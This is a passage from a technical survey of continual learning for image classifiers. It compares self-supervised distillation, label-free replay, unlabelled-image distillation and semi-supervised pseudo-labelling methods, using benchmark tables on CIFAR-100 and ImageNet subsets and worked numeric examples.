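Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ is the self-supervised loss, $f_t$ is the current network, $f_{t-1}$ is the frozen copy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This loss leaves the encoder almost no room to change, because any feature it learns from the new images makes its output differ from the frozen copy's, which raises the loss. Learning without Forgetting leaves some room, because many different features can give the same class predictions.

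In *Continually Learning Self-Supervised Representations with Projected Functional Regularization*, Gomez-Villa, Twardowski and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with the Barlow Twins loss on Tiny-ImageNet in four tasks, without labels or stored images, then fitted a linear probe over all 200 classes. Direct feature matching, which is meant to reduce forgetting, reached only 36.6% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for fine-tuning. On four-task CIFAR-100, feature matching did help, reaching 57.8% against 54.8% for fine-tuning.

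Their own method, projected functional regularisation (PFR), places a second small network $g$ between the two sets of features. This distillation projector maps the current features back to the old ones before the comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(f_t(x)),\, f_{t-1}(x)\big)$$

Suppose an encoder trained on cats and dogs has three outputs. The first responds to patterned coats, the second to plain coats, and the third does nothing. A frozen copy of this encoder gives a spotted cow the vector (1, 0, 0). During training on cows and horses, the encoder starts to detect horns with its third output, and the cow's vector becomes (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its cosine similarity to the old vector is 0.6, so direct matching pushes the horn feature back towards zero. A distillation projector that copies the first two outputs and drops the third gives (0.6, 0, 0), which has a similarity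 of 1 to the old vector, so the distillation loss doesn't push against the horn feature.

The loss still penalises lost information. If the cow and the horse ended up with the same vector, $g$ would give the same output for both, and that output could have a similarity of at most about 0.71 to both old vectors. But, as with Learning without Forgetting, the loss can preserve only the features that the new images activate.

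PFR reached 42.3% on Tiny-ImageNet and 59.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 46.0% and 65.4% for joint training. The looser constraint also kept the features more stable. On CIFAR-100, the similarity between the first task's features before and after the later tasks, measured by centred kernel alignment, was 0.82 with PFR, 0.72 with direct matching and 0.69 with fine-tuning.

### CaSSLe

Fini, Turrisi da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners*, had the same idea in the same year. Their method, CaSSLe, has no separate distillation loss and no weight to tune. It reuses whatever self-supervised loss trains the encoder:

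$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}(z^A, z^B) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}\big(g(z^A),\, \bar z^A\big)$$

One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 256 unlabelled images from the current task and make two augmented views, A and B, of each.
2. Run both views through the current encoder and its projector to get $z^A$ and $z^B$, and through the frozen copy to get $\bar z^A$ and $\bar z^B$.
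3. Compute the ordinary self-supervised loss between $z^A$ and $z^B$.
4. Pass $z^A$ through $g$ and compute the same kind of loss between the result and $\bar z^A$. Do the same for view B.
5. Add the terms and update the current network and $g$. The frozen copy receives no gradient.

In step 4, SimCLR's loss pushes the mapped vector to be more similar to the old vector of the same image than to those of other images. Barlow Twins' loss pushes each dimension of the mapped vector to correlate with the same dimension of the old vector and with no other. SwAV's loss trains the network to predict, from the mapped vector, the cluster to which the frozen copy assigns the image.

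Fini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each of six objectives on five successive tasks of twenty classes each, using no labels or stored images. They then trained a linear probe on fully labeled data from all 100 classes, without giving it task identity. Forward transfer is the probe's accuracy on a task just before the encoder trains on it, minus the accuracy of a network with random weights, averaged over every task but the first. The tables give percentages, and arrows go from the fine-tuning result to the CaSSLe result. MoCo-v2+ is MoCo-v2 with a symmetric loss. VICReg uses no negatives and keeps the features varied and uncorrelated.

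| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Joint training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 54.3 → 60.4 | 70.9 | 39.2 → 42.2 |
| BYOL | 52.7 → 62.2 | 70.5 | 35.9 → 42.2 |
| MoCo-v2+ | 47.3 → 59.5 | 69.9 | 33.4 → 39.6 |
| SimCLR | 48.9 → 58.3 | 65.8 | 33.5 → 36.4 |
| SwAV | 55.5 → 57.8 | 64.9 | 32.8 → 34.5 |
| VICReg | 51.5 → 53.6 | 68.5 | 36.4 → 41.1 |
| Cross-entropy with labels, fine-tuning | 54.1 | 75.6 | 36.5 |

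| ImageNet-100 | Accuracy | Joint training | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 63.1 → 68.2 | 80.4 | 10.7 → 1.3 | 44.4 → 47.9 |
| BYOL | 66.0 → 66.4 | 80.3 | 2.9 → 1.1 | 43.2 → 46.6 |
| MoCo-v2+ | 62.0 → 68.8 | 79.3 | 8.4 → 1.5 | 41.6 → 46.8 |
| SimCLR | 61.5 → 68.0 | 77.5 | 8.1 → 2.2 | 40.3 → 45.8 |
| SwAV | 64.4 → 66.0 | 74.3 | 4.3 → 0.2 | 42.8 → 43.6 |
| VICReg | 61.3 → 64.8 | 79.4 | 7.9 → 4.3 | 42.0 → 45.3 |
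| Cross-entropy with labels, fine-tuning | 63.1 | 81.9 | 5.6 | 42.5 |

CaSSLe improved all six objectives on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, forgetting (the drop from each task's best score) was already 1 point or less under fine-tuning for every objective, so reducing it can't explain gains of up to 12 points. The encoder learned more useful features over successive tasks, as the higher forward transfer also suggests. On ImageNet-100, CaSSLe also reduced forgetting. It still ended 7 to 15 points below joint training on both datasets.

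Plain fine-tuning gained little from later tasks in a control experiment on ImageNet-100. Fini and colleagues trained an encoder on only a fifth of the classes, for five times as long. With SimCLR it scored 63.1%, compared with 61.5% for an encoder fine-tuned through all five tasks. With Barlow Twins the two were about equal. CaSSLe beat both encoders by about 5 points or more, so training on the later tasks did help when distillation was used.

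Much of the gain comes from the distillation projector $g$. Without it, five-task CIFAR-100 accuracy was 52.6% for SimCLR, 57.3% for Barlow Twins and 58.6% for BYOL, roughly midway between fine-tuning and the full method. A nonlinear $g$ could in principle recover old information that a linear probe can't, which would make the distillation loss a poor guide to probe accuracy. But making $g$ linear lowered SimCLR's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

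Labels still help. CaSSLe combined with the supervised contrastive loss reached 69.6% on ImageNet-100, higher than with any of the six objectives that don't use labels.

CaSSLe adds about 30% to training time and memory, and it needs to know when a new task begins. In *Regularizing with Pseudo-Negatives for Continual Self-Supervised Learning*, Cha, Cho and Moon (2023) ran CaSSLe's published code on ImageNet-100 and got scores 2 to 6 points lower than the original results. Their fine-tuned networks also scored lower, so CaSSLe still improved on fine-tuning. With SimCLR, the gain was 6.4 points in their runs and 6.5 in the original.

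### Differences between objectives

BYOL trains a network to match a slowly moving average of itself. Fini and colleagues found it unstable under fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. Their distillation method, CaSSLe, removed the instability and raised accuracy by 9.5 points, but the gain on ImageNet-100 was only 0.4 points. When they split ImageNet-100 at random, so that every task could contain every class, CaSSLe lowered BYOL's accuracy from 74.0% to 73.3%. They attribute these results to BYOL's moving average, which already retains some information about the past, and to the similarity of the tasks, which makes preventing forgetting less important.

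Barlow Twins standardises each output over the batch, whereas many distillation losses scale each image's vector to length 1. Fini and colleagues think scaling to length 1 discards information that Barlow Twins needs. PODNet and Less-Forget, which both scale vectors this way, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only about 2 points with Barlow Twins but by 5 to 6 points with BYOL.

SwAV gained little from CaSSLe under a linear probe on either dataset. Under a kNN probe on ImageNet-100, its accuracy fell slightly, from 60.0% to 59.7%, while the other five methods improved. The probe may explain the drop. When Fini and colleagues used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, CaSSLe raised SwAV's accuracy from 56.9% to 58.7%.

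### Changing the teacher or the negatives

PFR and CaSSLe train one network to learn the new task and retain the old one at the same time. *Plasticity-Optimized Complementary Networks for Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Gomez-Villa, Twardowski and colleagues, 2023) introduces POCON, which divides this work between two networks and stores no images. An expert network first trains on the new task without constraint. The main network then learns from two frozen teachers, the expert and a copy of itself from before the new task, using a separate projector for each. The main network's updated weights initialize the next expert.

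The table compares it with the single-network methods by linear-probe accuracy (%) over all 100 classes, without task identity. All use Barlow Twins and a ResNet-18. Joint training reached 65.4% on CIFAR-100 and 71.1% on ImageNet-100.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 4 tasks | 20 tasks | 100 tasks | ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | 20 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 54.8 | 45.0 | 27.0 | 56.1 | 42.7 | 21.0 |
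| CaSSLe | 59.8 | 49.6 | 42.1 | 67.6 | 53.9 | 36.4 |
| PFR | 59.7 | 44.8 | 43.3 | 66.1 | 54.8 | 38.3 |
| POCON | 63.7 | 56.8 | 48.9 | 66.3 | 59.3 | 45.4 |

With 100 tasks of one class each, fine-tuning ends close to the 23% that a ResNet-18 with random weights gets on CIFAR-100. POCON's lead is largest with many small tasks. With four tasks on Tiny-ImageNet, it scored 41.0%, below both CaSSLe (46.4%) and fine-tuning (42.0%). POCON also trains for longer. On CIFAR-100, its expert takes 250 epochs per task and its main network another 500, and the methods were compared without equalising computation.

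Cha, Cho and Moon kept the single network and changed the negatives. Their method, pseudo-negative regularisation (PNR), adds the frozen copy's outputs to the denominator of the contrastive loss:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i^A \cdot z_i^B/\tau)}{\sum_{z \in N_i} \exp(z_i^A \cdot z/\tau) + \sum_{\bar z \in \bar N_i} \exp(z_i^A \cdot \bar z/\tau)}$$

The set $N_i$ contains the current network's other outputs, and $\bar N_i$ contains the frozen copy's. The distillation loss likewise uses the current network's outputs as extra negatives. This is meant to keep new features away from the regions that old features occupy. But with SimCLR, all the negatives come from the current batch, so the loss still never compares a cow with a cat.

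PNR's gains over CaSSLe depend heavily on the objective. On ten-task ImageNet-100, PNR raised accuracy from 52.7% to 60.8% with MoCo, but only from 54.6% to 54.8% with SimCLR. MoCo's queue supplies 65,536 negatives, and shrinking it to 256 on five-task CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Doubling CaSSLe's queue did not close its gap with PNR. For objectives without negatives, PNR pushes an image's mapped features away from the frozen copy's features for the image's other view. This added about 2 points to BYOL on class-incremental CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, although it is an odd choice because both views show the same thing.

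All these methods copy the network at a task boundary. Cignoni, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *CLA*, dropped that requirement for online learning, where images arrive in small batches, each batch comes only once, and nothing marks a new task. Their teacher is a moving average of the network's own weights:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta$$

If CIFAR-100 is split into 20 tasks and the teacher is updated once per incoming batch of ten images, each task gives 225 updates. By the end of a task, about 80% of the teacher still comes from the network's weights before that task, but only about a tenth comes from its weights before the last ten tasks. The teacher therefore smooths recent changes but can't preserve what the network learned much earlier. For this reason, CLA also stores images and applies distillation only to them, which leaves the network free to learn from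 new images.

### Replay without labels

A small replay buffer helps little when training schedules are long. Fini and colleagues tested plain replay with 500 stored images on five-task CIFAR-100, and it raised accuracy over fine-tuning by 1.4 points with SimCLR, 0.3 with Barlow Twins and 2.0 with BYOL. With Barlow Twins, forgetting rose from 0.4 to 3.0 points. They trained for 500 epochs per task. If each batch of 256 new images came with 32 stored ones, every stored image would appear about 1,250 times per task, against 500 for a new image, and the network would fit the peculiarities of the stored images. Self-supervised replay also lacks the stored labels that let supervised replay retrain the classifier head on old classes.

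Without labels, a learner can't store the same number of images per class, so it has to choose which images to keep by other criteria. Masip and colleagues describe several. Some methods cluster the features and keep images from every cluster. One method keeps a mixture of images whose features barely change under augmentation and images whose features change most. Another keeps the images furthest from a learned set of typical features, on the view that these are the hardest. LUMP changes how the learner uses stored images, by blending them with new ones.

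CLA, an online method, drops the oldest image from its buffer whenever a new one arrives. With a 2,500-image buffer, 128 stored images in each training batch, and three training passes per incoming batch, each image is used about 38 times before it is dropped. Reservoir sampling instead keeps a uniform sample of everything seen so far, so an early image that survives is used far more often. Cignoni and colleagues argue that this repetition causes overfitting.

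*CLIMB* (Lefebvre, Duffner and Lefort, 2026) compared such rules at equal computation. Its own buffer groups similar images around centres in feature space. An image unlike any existing centre starts a new one, and a centre that collects 30 images moves to long-term storage. When that storage is full, the two most similar centres merge. The table gives linear-probe accuracy after 20 tasks on ImageNet-100, with SimCLR's loss, a ResNet-18 and 2,500 stored images. The distillation uses CLA's moving-average teacher.

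| Training | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No buffer, no distillation | 22.6 |
| Grouped buffer, no distillation | 50.8 |
| Reservoir buffer with distillation | 48.6 |
| Oldest-out buffer with distillation | 51.0 |
| Least-correlated images with distillation | 51.0 |
| Grouped buffer with distillation (CLIMB) | 52.9 |
| Joint training, same computation | 53.9 |

Replay adds 28 points and distillation about 2 more, whereas distillation mattered more than replay in the offline experiments. But most of the 28 points probably have little to do with remembering old classes. Each task brings more than 5,000 images, so the oldest-out buffer holds less than half a task and contains no old classes for most of the stream. It still performs as well as the buffer of least-correlated images. It may help mainly by supplying larger batches and repeated views, since SimCLR gets only 18 negatives per view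 from ten incoming images but 274 from 138 images. The grouped buffer, which does keep old classes, adds another 2 points.

On CIFAR-100 the choice of buffer mattered less. CLIMB ended at 44.1% and the least-correlated method, MinRed, at 43.9%, while joint training reached 50.5%.

Some of replay's benefit may also come from co-observation, which the online results don't isolate.

### The families on one benchmark

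Masip and colleagues sort the field into six families: distillation, weight regularisation, replay, changes to the architecture, model merging, and changes to the self-supervised objective. Only some of these families have results under a shared protocol. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on five-task CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, without task identity. All rows except PNR come from Fini and colleagues. Cha, Cho and Moon measured PNR with the same code, and their own CaSSLe runs scored 57.7%, 60.1% and 61.4%.

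| Method | Family | Stored images | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | 0 | 48.9 | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | weight regularisation | 0 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Plain replay | replay | 500 | 50.3 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| LUMP | replay | 500 | 52.3 | 57.8 | 56.4 |
| Less-Forget | direct feature distillation | 0 | 52.5 | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| CaSSLe | projected distillation | 0 | 58.3 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
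| PNR | projected distillation, new negatives | 0 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| Joint training | – | all | 65.8 | 70.9 | 70.5 |

Projected distillation performs best under every objective, and its lead over the other families of methods is larger than the differences among them. In Cha, Cho and Moon's own runs, PNR outperforms CaSSLe by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

CLA and CLIMB don't belong in this table because their CIFAR-100 runs train on about 3.7 million augmented views, while CaSSLe's train on about 50 million. Scores on ImageNet-100 also differ between research groups. Joint training with Barlow Twins and a ResNet-18 scored 80.4% for Fini and colleagues, 75.9% for Cha, Cho and Moon, and 71.1% in the POCON experiments. That 9-point spread is larger than most of the gains these papers report.

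The remaining families of methods have no comparable results here. Branch-Tuning, an architectural method, adds temporary branches to a frozen network for each task and then folds them into the original layers. Model merging averages the weights of successive checkpoints. It adds little overhead, but Masip and colleagues found few attempts to use it in this setting.

### Beyond small benchmarks

In July 2026, Masip and colleagues criticized this evidence mainly for coming from small images, small networks and short sequences. They also objected that many studies test only one kind of objective, although CaSSLe's results show that the same remedy can help one objective and do little for another. CLA improves little with more computation unless it also gets more replay data, which is a bad sign for larger runs.

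Cha, Cho and Moon ran one of the few larger tests, using all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50, with a single run per setting. Over ten tasks with MoCo, CaSSLe scored 43.4%, barely above fine-tuning's 42.6%, while PNR reached 55.9% and joint training 60.6%. With BYOL, CaSSLe helped more, raising accuracy from 57.2% to 61.9%, and PNR added less than a point. The largest continual-training experiments in the survey use models that learn from images paired with captions. In those experiments, replay is often critical and weight regularisation does worse than the alternatives. Captions supply information that an image-only learner lacks, so it is unclear whether the same ranking would hold for the methods in this section.

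## Passing on old classes through unlabelled images

Learning without Forgetting distils the old network into the new one using the new task's images, which may have little in common with the old classes. Distillation can use any other photograph too, because the target is the old network's output and not a label. Unlabelled photographs cost almost nothing, and the learner can discard them after use, so the old classes take up no permanent storage.

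### What one photograph constrains

Suppose a network has learned cats and dogs, then cows and horses, and is now learning goats and sheep. An unlabelled photograph shows a fox, which is in none of these classes. A frozen copy of the old network gives it scores of 3.0 for dog, 2.0 for cat, 0.5 for cow and 0 for horse, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.67, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.03. After some training on goats and sheep, the current network's scores for the same classes are 2.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.36, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.05.

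The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to each score is the current probability minus the old one. It is −0.30 for dog and +0.17 for cow, so a training step raises the dog score and lowers the cow score. The step also changes the scores of other images whose features overlap with the fox's. At a learning rate of 0.1, if an old photograph of a dog has features whose dot product with the fox's is 3, its dog score gains 0.14 relative to its cow score. The fox image therefore helps the model keep recognising dogs better than a teapot image would, even though no dog images remain in the training data.

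Many distillation methods apply a separate softmax to each old task. Suppose one old task was dog and cat, and another was cow and horse. An unlabelled image of a fox then constrains only the difference between the scores within each pair. If the current network raised both its cow and horse scores by 5, it would still match the old probabilities within each pair, but it would label the fox a cow.

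### Global distillation with outside images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild*, apply one softmax across all the old classes and call this global distillation. The old network has no outputs for goats and sheep, so copying it alone would hold back the new task. Their method therefore uses three teachers:

- The previous network, P, gives probabilities over all the old classes.
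- A network trained for the current task, C, gives probabilities over the new classes.
- An ensemble of the two, Q, gives probabilities over every class.

Neither P nor C has learned to tell a dog from a goat, so Q has to guess how to divide the probability between old and new classes. It keeps P's highest probability, $p_{\max}$, and gives the new classes a total share of

$$\varepsilon = (1 - p_{\max})\,\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{all}} - 1}$$

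The probabilities of the remaining old classes shrink to make room for the new ones. The formula assumes that all classes except the top one are equally likely on average. For the fox, two of the six classes are new, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.33 × 2/5, or 0.13. If C gives goat 0.75 and sheep 0.25, the targets are as follows.

| | Dog | Cat | Cow | Horse | Goat | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | – | – |
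| Q | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Q can cause errors when an unlabelled image shows a new class. For example, if P confidently labels a goat as a dog, Q trains the current network to do the same.

Each task after the first has four steps:

1. Look through up to a million images from the stream and keep as many as there are labelled training images. Choose 70% of them at random. For the other 30%, take the images that P assigns to old classes most confidently, with an equal quota for each class.
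2. Train C on the new task. Add a loss on the stored and outside images that is lowest when C spreads its probability evenly over the new classes.
3. Train the current network on the labels and on the outputs of P, C and Q.
4. Fine-tune the head alone, giving more weight to classes with fewer images, and discard the outside images.

The extra loss in step 2 matters because networks often give confident predictions for images unlike any they have trained on. The current network learns its calibration from C, then becomes P in the next task and chooses the images. An overconfident P would fill its quotas with irrelevant photographs.

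Lee and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 and on 100 ImageNet classes with images shrunk to 32 pixels, each split into ten tasks. They used 500 labelled images per class and a replay buffer of 2,000 images, and did not tell the model which task a test image came from. The unlabelled stream combined 80 million small web photographs with the full ImageNet collection, after removing the classes of both benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, leaving out the first task, without and with the unlabelled images. E2E was the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

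| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | 59.5 → 61.2 | 47.3 → 49.2 |
| E2E | 62.6 → 64.3 | 50.8 → 52.8 |
| Global distillation | 65.0 → 68.1 | 53.7 → 57.7 |
| Replay of all old data | 77.6 | 66.9 |

Unlabelled outside images helped every method, but they reduced forgetting substantially only with global distillation. On CIFAR-100, global distillation's forgetting score fell from 12.1 to 7.7 points, while E2E's stayed at about 13.

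A further test on ten-task CIFAR-100 varied how the method chose the images:

| Outside images | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 12.1 |
| Random | 67.6 | 9.0 |
| Most confidently assigned to old classes | 66.0 | 7.8 |
| Both kinds | 68.1 | 7.7 |

Random images produced most of the gain in accuracy, although they came from classes the network had never learned. The confidently assigned images reduced forgetting more. Lee and colleagues also grouped the stream's ImageNet classes by their distance from the training classes in ImageNet's hierarchy of concepts. Accuracy fell as the distance grew, but even the most distant images were better than none.

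### Streams that contain the old classes

In practice, old classes may well appear again without labels. *Memory-Efficient Semi-Supervised Continual Learning* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) simulated this with CIFAR-100. It kept the labels for 100 images per class and used the other 400 as an unlabelled stream. With ten tasks, the learner received 4,000 unlabelled images per task, about 40 from each of the 100 classes. This stream acts as a replay buffer without labels, mixed with images of classes the network has yet to learn.

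DistillMatch has to find images of the old classes among the unlabelled ones. It trains a separate network to score how well an image fits the classes seen so far, and holds back half of the labelled images to set a threshold on that score. When there is no replay buffer, the threshold lets through half of the held-back images. If an unlabelled image passes, the old network's top class becomes its pseudo-label, and the current network trains on it with a softmax over all classes. DistillMatch also uses ordinary distillation within each old task, a consistency loss that helps with the current task, and weights that balance the classes.

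The table gives last accuracy in per cent, with no replay buffer and no task identity at test time.

| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15.6 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| E2E, distilling within each task | 12.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Global distillation | 32.1 | 21.4 | 13.4 |
| DistillMatch | 44.8 | 37.5 | 21.0 |
| Joint training | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |

E2E used the same unlabelled images, which included old classes, but did no better than fine-tuning, as the fox example would suggest. With ten tasks, removing the pseudo-labels for old classes cut DistillMatch's accuracy from 37.5% to 7.7%, while removing any other component lowered it by 2 to 7 points.

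Plain replay needed about 935 stored labelled images to match DistillMatch's accuracy averaged over the ten tasks. The stream supplied 40,000 unlabelled images over those tasks, so it took about 43 of them to replace one stored image. Smith and colleagues report a saving of 0.23 stored images per unlabelled image because they divide 935 by the 4,000 unlabelled images in one task.

The advantage also depends on which classes the unlabelled stream contains. In a second experiment, each of 20 tasks had five related classes, such as five kinds of flower. The replay buffer held 400 images, or four per class. The classes in the stream were determined by broader groups, such as flowers, fruit and trees together. The table gives last accuracy in per cent. Replay without unlabelled images scored 14.6%.

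| Classes in the unlabelled stream | Best method distilling within tasks | Global distillation | DistillMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| 20 at random for each task | 19.9 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| Only other broad groups | 20.1 | 18.1 | 20.7 |
| Only the task's own broad group | 18.9 | 17.9 | 19.7 |

DistillMatch's lead over distillation within tasks shrinks from 4.3 points to less than one point, which is within the variation between runs. In the last row, removing DistillMatch's pseudo-labels for old classes lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points. A stream limited to classes related to the current task contains few old classes to label, so most of the benefit has to come from something other than these pseudo-labels.

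Smith and colleagues blame global distillation's poor results on its assumption that the stream contains no images of the current classes. This is the problem with Q and the goat, but it can't be the whole explanation, because global distillation did almost as badly with streams from other broad groups, which contain no current classes, and better with streams covering all 100 classes, which include the current ones. DistillMatch also has a weakness, because its detector became less accurate as the number of tasks grew.

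Some later methods instead distil through unlabelled images of the current task's classes, as in *Divide-and-Conquer for Enhancing Unlabeled Learning, Stability, and Plasticity* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

### Predicting gradients instead of labels

A pseudo-label forces every image into a known class, so the fox has to become a dog or a cat. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Predict Gradients for Semi-Supervised Continual Learning*, avoid this by predicting the gradient directly. A small network takes the class scores $z$ and produces a vector $g$ to use in place of the gradient. It learns from labelled images by minimising

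$$\ell(z - \eta g,\; y)$$

which is the classification loss after a step along $-g$. For an unlabelled image, the method scales $g$ to a small fraction of the length of the last labelled image's gradient (0.5% on CIFAR-100) and sends it back through the main network as usual.

The tests were task-incremental, so the network only had to choose among the classes of one task. CIFAR-100 was split into twenty tasks of five classes, with all 500 labels per class, and the network trained on each image once. The base method was GEM, which uses stored images to block updates that would harm old tasks. Unlabelled images from Tiny-ImageNet raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.92% to 68.74%, while pseudo-labels lowered it to 65.44%.

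Two details weaken this result. The pseudo-labels were right less than 1% of the time, so they were a weak baseline. Random vectors scaled in the same way also raised accuracy, to 67.71%, so nearly half the gain did not depend on information from the images.

The choice of images had a modest effect. Photographs of birds gave 68.03% and photographs of aircraft 67.05%, compared with 66.92% without unlabelled images. Using all of Tiny-ImageNet instead of a fifth of it removed almost all of the gain. With a stronger base method on the same dataset, predicted gradients added 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs.

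### Classes that return

In some settings, old classes come back with labels as well. *Technical Report for CVPR 2024 5th CLVISION Challenge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that took second place in one such competition. The competition had 50 steps, each with 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled images from a subset of ImageNet showing birds, sea animals and bugs. The replay buffer had 200 slots of at most 1,024 numbers each, enough for a feature vector but not for a full-size photograph.

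The method uses the unlabelled images to distil the features and outputs of three earlier networks, and adds a self-supervised loss for predicting how far an image has been rotated. Final accuracy over the 100 labelled classes was 5.82% for fine-tuning and 19.54% for a baseline with feature replay. Adding distillation raised the baseline to 39.82%, and then adding the rotation loss raised it to 42.00%.

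Most of the gain from distillation came from matching features directly, which had held back learning in Gomez-Villa and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet runs. Kim and colleagues start with a small weight on the matching loss and increase it with each step, which leaves the network free to change in the early steps. The competition used three kinds of unlabelled stream: images from the step's own classes, from any of the 100 labelled classes, or from the whole dataset, including 30 extra classes. Kim and colleagues report a single accuracy for each method, so their results don't show how much the choice of stream mattered.

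### Images from deployment

A network already receives unlabelled images while in use. *Dual-Phase Continual Learning* (Singh, Aljundi and Belilovsky, 2024; journal version 2026) uses them to restore performance on earlier tasks in CLIP, a model pre-trained on images paired with captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of each class name, so a new class needs no new head weights.

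DoSAPP keeps two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student trains on each labelled task, changing only a tenth of the weights in one layer of each transformer block. The teacher is a moving average of the student and changes more slowly. After each task, both copies score every unlabelled image that arrives, and the copy that gives its top class the higher score supplies the pseudo-label. The student trains on the image once, the image is then discarded, and the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

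Singh and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and used all the training labels, with no replay buffer and no task identity at test time. They used half of the test images as the deployment stream and the other half to measure accuracy. DoSAPP reached 79.16%, compared with 67.30% without the deployment phase and 46.26% for ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP. CLIP scored 68.25% before any of this training, so DoSAPP without the deployment phase did slightly worse than the original model.

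The deployment images are only a partial substitute for a replay buffer. Fine-tuning with 1,000 stored images scored 82.86% on CIFAR-100 and beat buffer-free DoSAPP on three of the five datasets tested. DoSAPP did better on photographs of cars and birds.

CIFAR-100 had about 5,000 deployment images, or 50 per class. Using a quarter of them gave 73.97% accuracy, more than half of the gain from using them all. Adding random noise to all the deployment images lowered accuracy on clean images to 75.67%.

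The method relies on old classes continuing to appear. When Singh and colleagues skewed the stream so that some classes were rare or missing, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 75.70%, still well above the result without deployment images. On a dataset of aircraft models, accuracy was 35.99% with the skewed stream, 39.14% with a balanced one and 35.42% with no deployment phase.

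## Learning each task from a few labels and many unlabelled images

DistillMatch could rehearse old classes because unlabelled images of them kept appearing in its stream. In most work on semi-supervised class-incremental learning, each task brings only images of its new classes, a few labelled and many unlabelled. When the task ends, the learner keeps only what fits in a replay buffer. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and 20 labels per class, a task has 200 labelled and 4,800 unlabelled images. Unless stated otherwise, the networks in this section start from random weights and choose among all the classes seen so far, without being given the task identity.

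### Overfitting the labels and forgetting the unlabelled images

With so few labels, a network can fit every labelled image and still recognise few others. Boschini, Buzzega and colleagues (2022), in *Continual semi-supervised learning through contrastive interpolation consistency*, found that this overfitting becomes entangled with forgetting. Low accuracy on an old class may mean that the network forgot the class or never learned it. Kang, Fini and colleagues (2022), in *A soft nearest-neighbor framework for continual semi-supervised learning*, ran plain replay on the labelled images of ten-task CIFAR-100 with a buffer of 500 images. Final accuracy was 17.1% with 125 labels per class and 8.2% with four.

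A semi-supervised network also learns from the unlabelled images, and it can forget what it learned from them. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Sub-graph Distillation for Robust Semi-supervised Continual Learning*, replayed every old labelled image in later tasks but no unlabelled ones. Test accuracy still fell, and accuracy on the old unlabelled images fell with it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ORDisCo*, also replayed all the labelled data seen so far and still scored below joint training. They attributed the remaining gap to forgetting the unlabelled data. Forgetting may not explain the whole gap, since Hess and colleagues' ensembles keep every earlier encoder and still score below joint training.

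### How confident pseudo-labels go wrong

Several of these methods build on FixMatch, which Kihyuk Sohn and colleagues published in 2020. FixMatch makes two copies of each unlabelled image, a weakly altered one (shifted or mirrored) and a strongly distorted one. If $p$ holds the network's class probabilities for the weak copy and $q$ those for the strong copy, the loss is

$$\mathbb{1}\big[\max_k p_k \ge 0.95\big]\cdot\big(-\log q_{\hat y}\big), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_k p_k$$

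The predicted class of the easy copy becomes the training label for the hard one. Images below the threshold contribute nothing.

The threshold applies to confidence, which can stay high while accuracy falls if the classifier head drifts. Suppose the buffer holds an unlabelled photograph of a cat, and the head scores it 5 for cat and 1 for cow when the cow class arrives. The probability of cat is 0.98, so FixMatch labels it correctly. Training on cows then raises the cow score of many images, including this one. After a rise of a little more than 1 point, neither class reaches 0.95 and FixMatch ignores the photograph. After a rise of about 7 points, the probability of cow passes 0.95, and FixMatch starts training the network to call the cat a cow.

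The frozen copy of the old network has not drifted, but it learned from the same few labels and makes many mistakes. Fan and colleagues combined FixMatch with *iCaRL* on ten-task CIFAR-100 with 20 labels per class. Applying *iCaRL*'s distillation to the stored unlabelled images lowered accuracy, and replacing the old network's wrong targets with the true labels raised it. In a second experiment, using the old network's predictions as pseudo-labels for stored images also lowered accuracy over several tasks.

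Kang and colleagues trained a semi-supervised network, used it to label the unlabelled images, and ran ordinary replay on the result. On CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, this beat replay on the true labels by half a percentage point with four labels per class, but was almost five points worse with 125 labels per class (12.3% against 17.1%). They suspect that wrongly labelled images displaced correctly labelled ones in the replay buffer.

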